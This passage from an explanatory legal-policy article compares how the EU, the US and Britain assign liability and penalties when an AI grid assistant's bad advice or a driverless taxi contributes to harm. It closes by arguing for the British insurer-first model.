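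The AI Act treats cars differently because the EU already requires vehicle types to be approved before sale. Most of the Act's duties do not apply directly to cars. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, so manufacturers must meet those requirements only to the extent that vehicle law includes them. The Act's "road traffic" category covers systems that manage traffic, such as signal-control software, not the software that drives a car.

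The high-risk duties for grids were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as lifts, the agreed date is 2 August 2028. Even after these dates, the Act will not apply directly to most cars.

### When an operator approves bad advice

Suppose an AI assistant recommends taking a power line out of service without accounting for another line already under repair, and a certified operator approves. A third line then fails, and 200,000 customers lose power for three hours.

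In the United States, investigators would ask whether the utility had broken a reliability standard, for example by failing to assess the network or by operating it outside its limits. The AI's mistake would not in itself be a breach. The operator's approval would not shift the penalty from the company to the operator. Customers would often struggle to recover their losses, because many utilities' terms of service exclude liability for ordinary negligence. In Texas they could not sue ERCOT, because the state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that it has sovereign immunity.

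In an EU country, the system operator would answer to the national regulator under electricity law, as Red Eléctrica is doing in Spain. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, the authorities could also investigate whether the supplier had tested the assistant properly and whether the control room had supervised it. They could penalise both companies, but only if the assistant counted as a safety component. The parties might well spend the first months of such a case arguing about that definition.

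Britain has no equivalent AI law for grids, so the energy regulator, Ofgem, would look at whether a company had broken its licence. After a blackout cut off more than a million customers in August 2019, two generating companies agreed to pay £4.5 million each because their plants had not stayed connected. Fining the system operator, NESO, would now be an odd punishment because the state has owned it since 2024, and the money would move from one public body to another.

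In all three systems, the operator who clicked "approve" is unlikely to pay. This is fair if the screen gave no sign of the missing line. But an employer could still dismiss the operator, and no regulator's penalty rules prevent a company from blaming human error in an internal report. The operator's best protection is the record of what the assistant retrieved and displayed.

### When a driverless car injures a pedestrian

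Suppose a driver swerves towards a pedestrian and flees, and a driverless taxi hits her after she steps into the road. A court values her injuries at one million pounds or dollars. It assigns 50 per cent of the fault to the taxi, 30 per cent to the missing driver and 20 per cent to the pedestrian.

In Britain, the taxi's insurer would pay the victim first under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if the taxi was legally recognised as self-driving. She would need to prove that the car had at least partly caused the accident while driving itself, but not that its software was defective. Her own carelessness could reduce the payment. The insurer could then recover money from others at fault, including the manufacturer. In Florida, each party generally pays only its own share, which is why the jury's percentages mattered so much in the Tesla case.

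| | Florida | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi company or its insurer pays | 500,000 | 800,000 |
| Who has to pursue the missing driver for 300,000 | The pedestrian | The insurer |
| Loss the pedestrian bears for her own fault | 200,000 | 200,000 |

If nobody finds the driver, the Florida pedestrian may lose the 300,000 unless other insurance covers it. She would also have to prove negligence or a defect in software that the company controls. However, she could ask for punitive damages, which British courts rarely award. NHTSA could order a recall if the crash revealed a defect, but a recall would not compensate her.

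Compensation within the EU depends on national traffic law. In Germany, the registered keeper of a vehicle is liable even if not at fault, and compulsory insurance covers the claim. A new EU directive on product liability adds a claim against the manufacturer for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and courts can presume a product was defective if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence.

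The regulatory consequences also differ. If the British Act were fully in force, the government could fine the responsible company or suspend its authorisation, and inspectors could separately investigate the cause. The government has not yet authorised any vehicle under the Act, so if the same accident happened today in one of Wayve's cars in London, the police would begin with the licensed driver.

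### One accountable company or shared fault

The case for holding a single company accountable is strongest when nobody else could have prevented the harm. A robotaxi passenger cannot brake and a pedestrian cannot inspect the code, but the company can change the software in every car, so penalizing the company is more likely to prevent the next injury than penalizing anyone else. Naming the accountable company in advance also makes it harder to shift blame to a remote contractor or a paralegal, and gives a city someone to contact before violations multiply.

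Shared fault describes most accidents more accurately than blaming a single party. Tesla did not make McGee reach for his phone, and making Tesla liable for everything would have given him less reason to watch the road. Making the system operator solely liable for the grid might have let Spain's power plants ignore their voltage control duties at the operator's expense. A company that must pay for every mistake by drivers, map suppliers and road authorities may also withdraw from places where its cars would have saved lives.

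Dividing fault takes time and evidence. Benavides's family waited more than six years for a verdict. During the case, Tesla said it did not have some of the crash data, but a forensic expert working for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer. A family without money for such an expert might have received nothing. Spain's regulator has had to open dozens of separate cases to establish who was at fault for one blackout.

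The British insurance rule is the better model for fully driverless cars because it separates compensating the victim from dividing the blame. The victim deals with one insurer, and the companies settle their shares afterwards. Shared fault can still influence how each company behaves, without making an injured person wait. For Level 2 cars and control rooms, where a person can intervene, it makes sense to give that person some responsibility, but only as much as the available time and information allowed.

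Even the British model needs reliable data, since an insurer cannot recover money from a manufacturer without knowing whether the software was driving. The Law Commissions, which reviewed the law for the British government, recommended storing this data for 39 months, three months longer than the usual limit for injury claims. The government has accepted that companies should share the data with insurers when a claim requires it, but in December 2025 it was still considering whether to require this.
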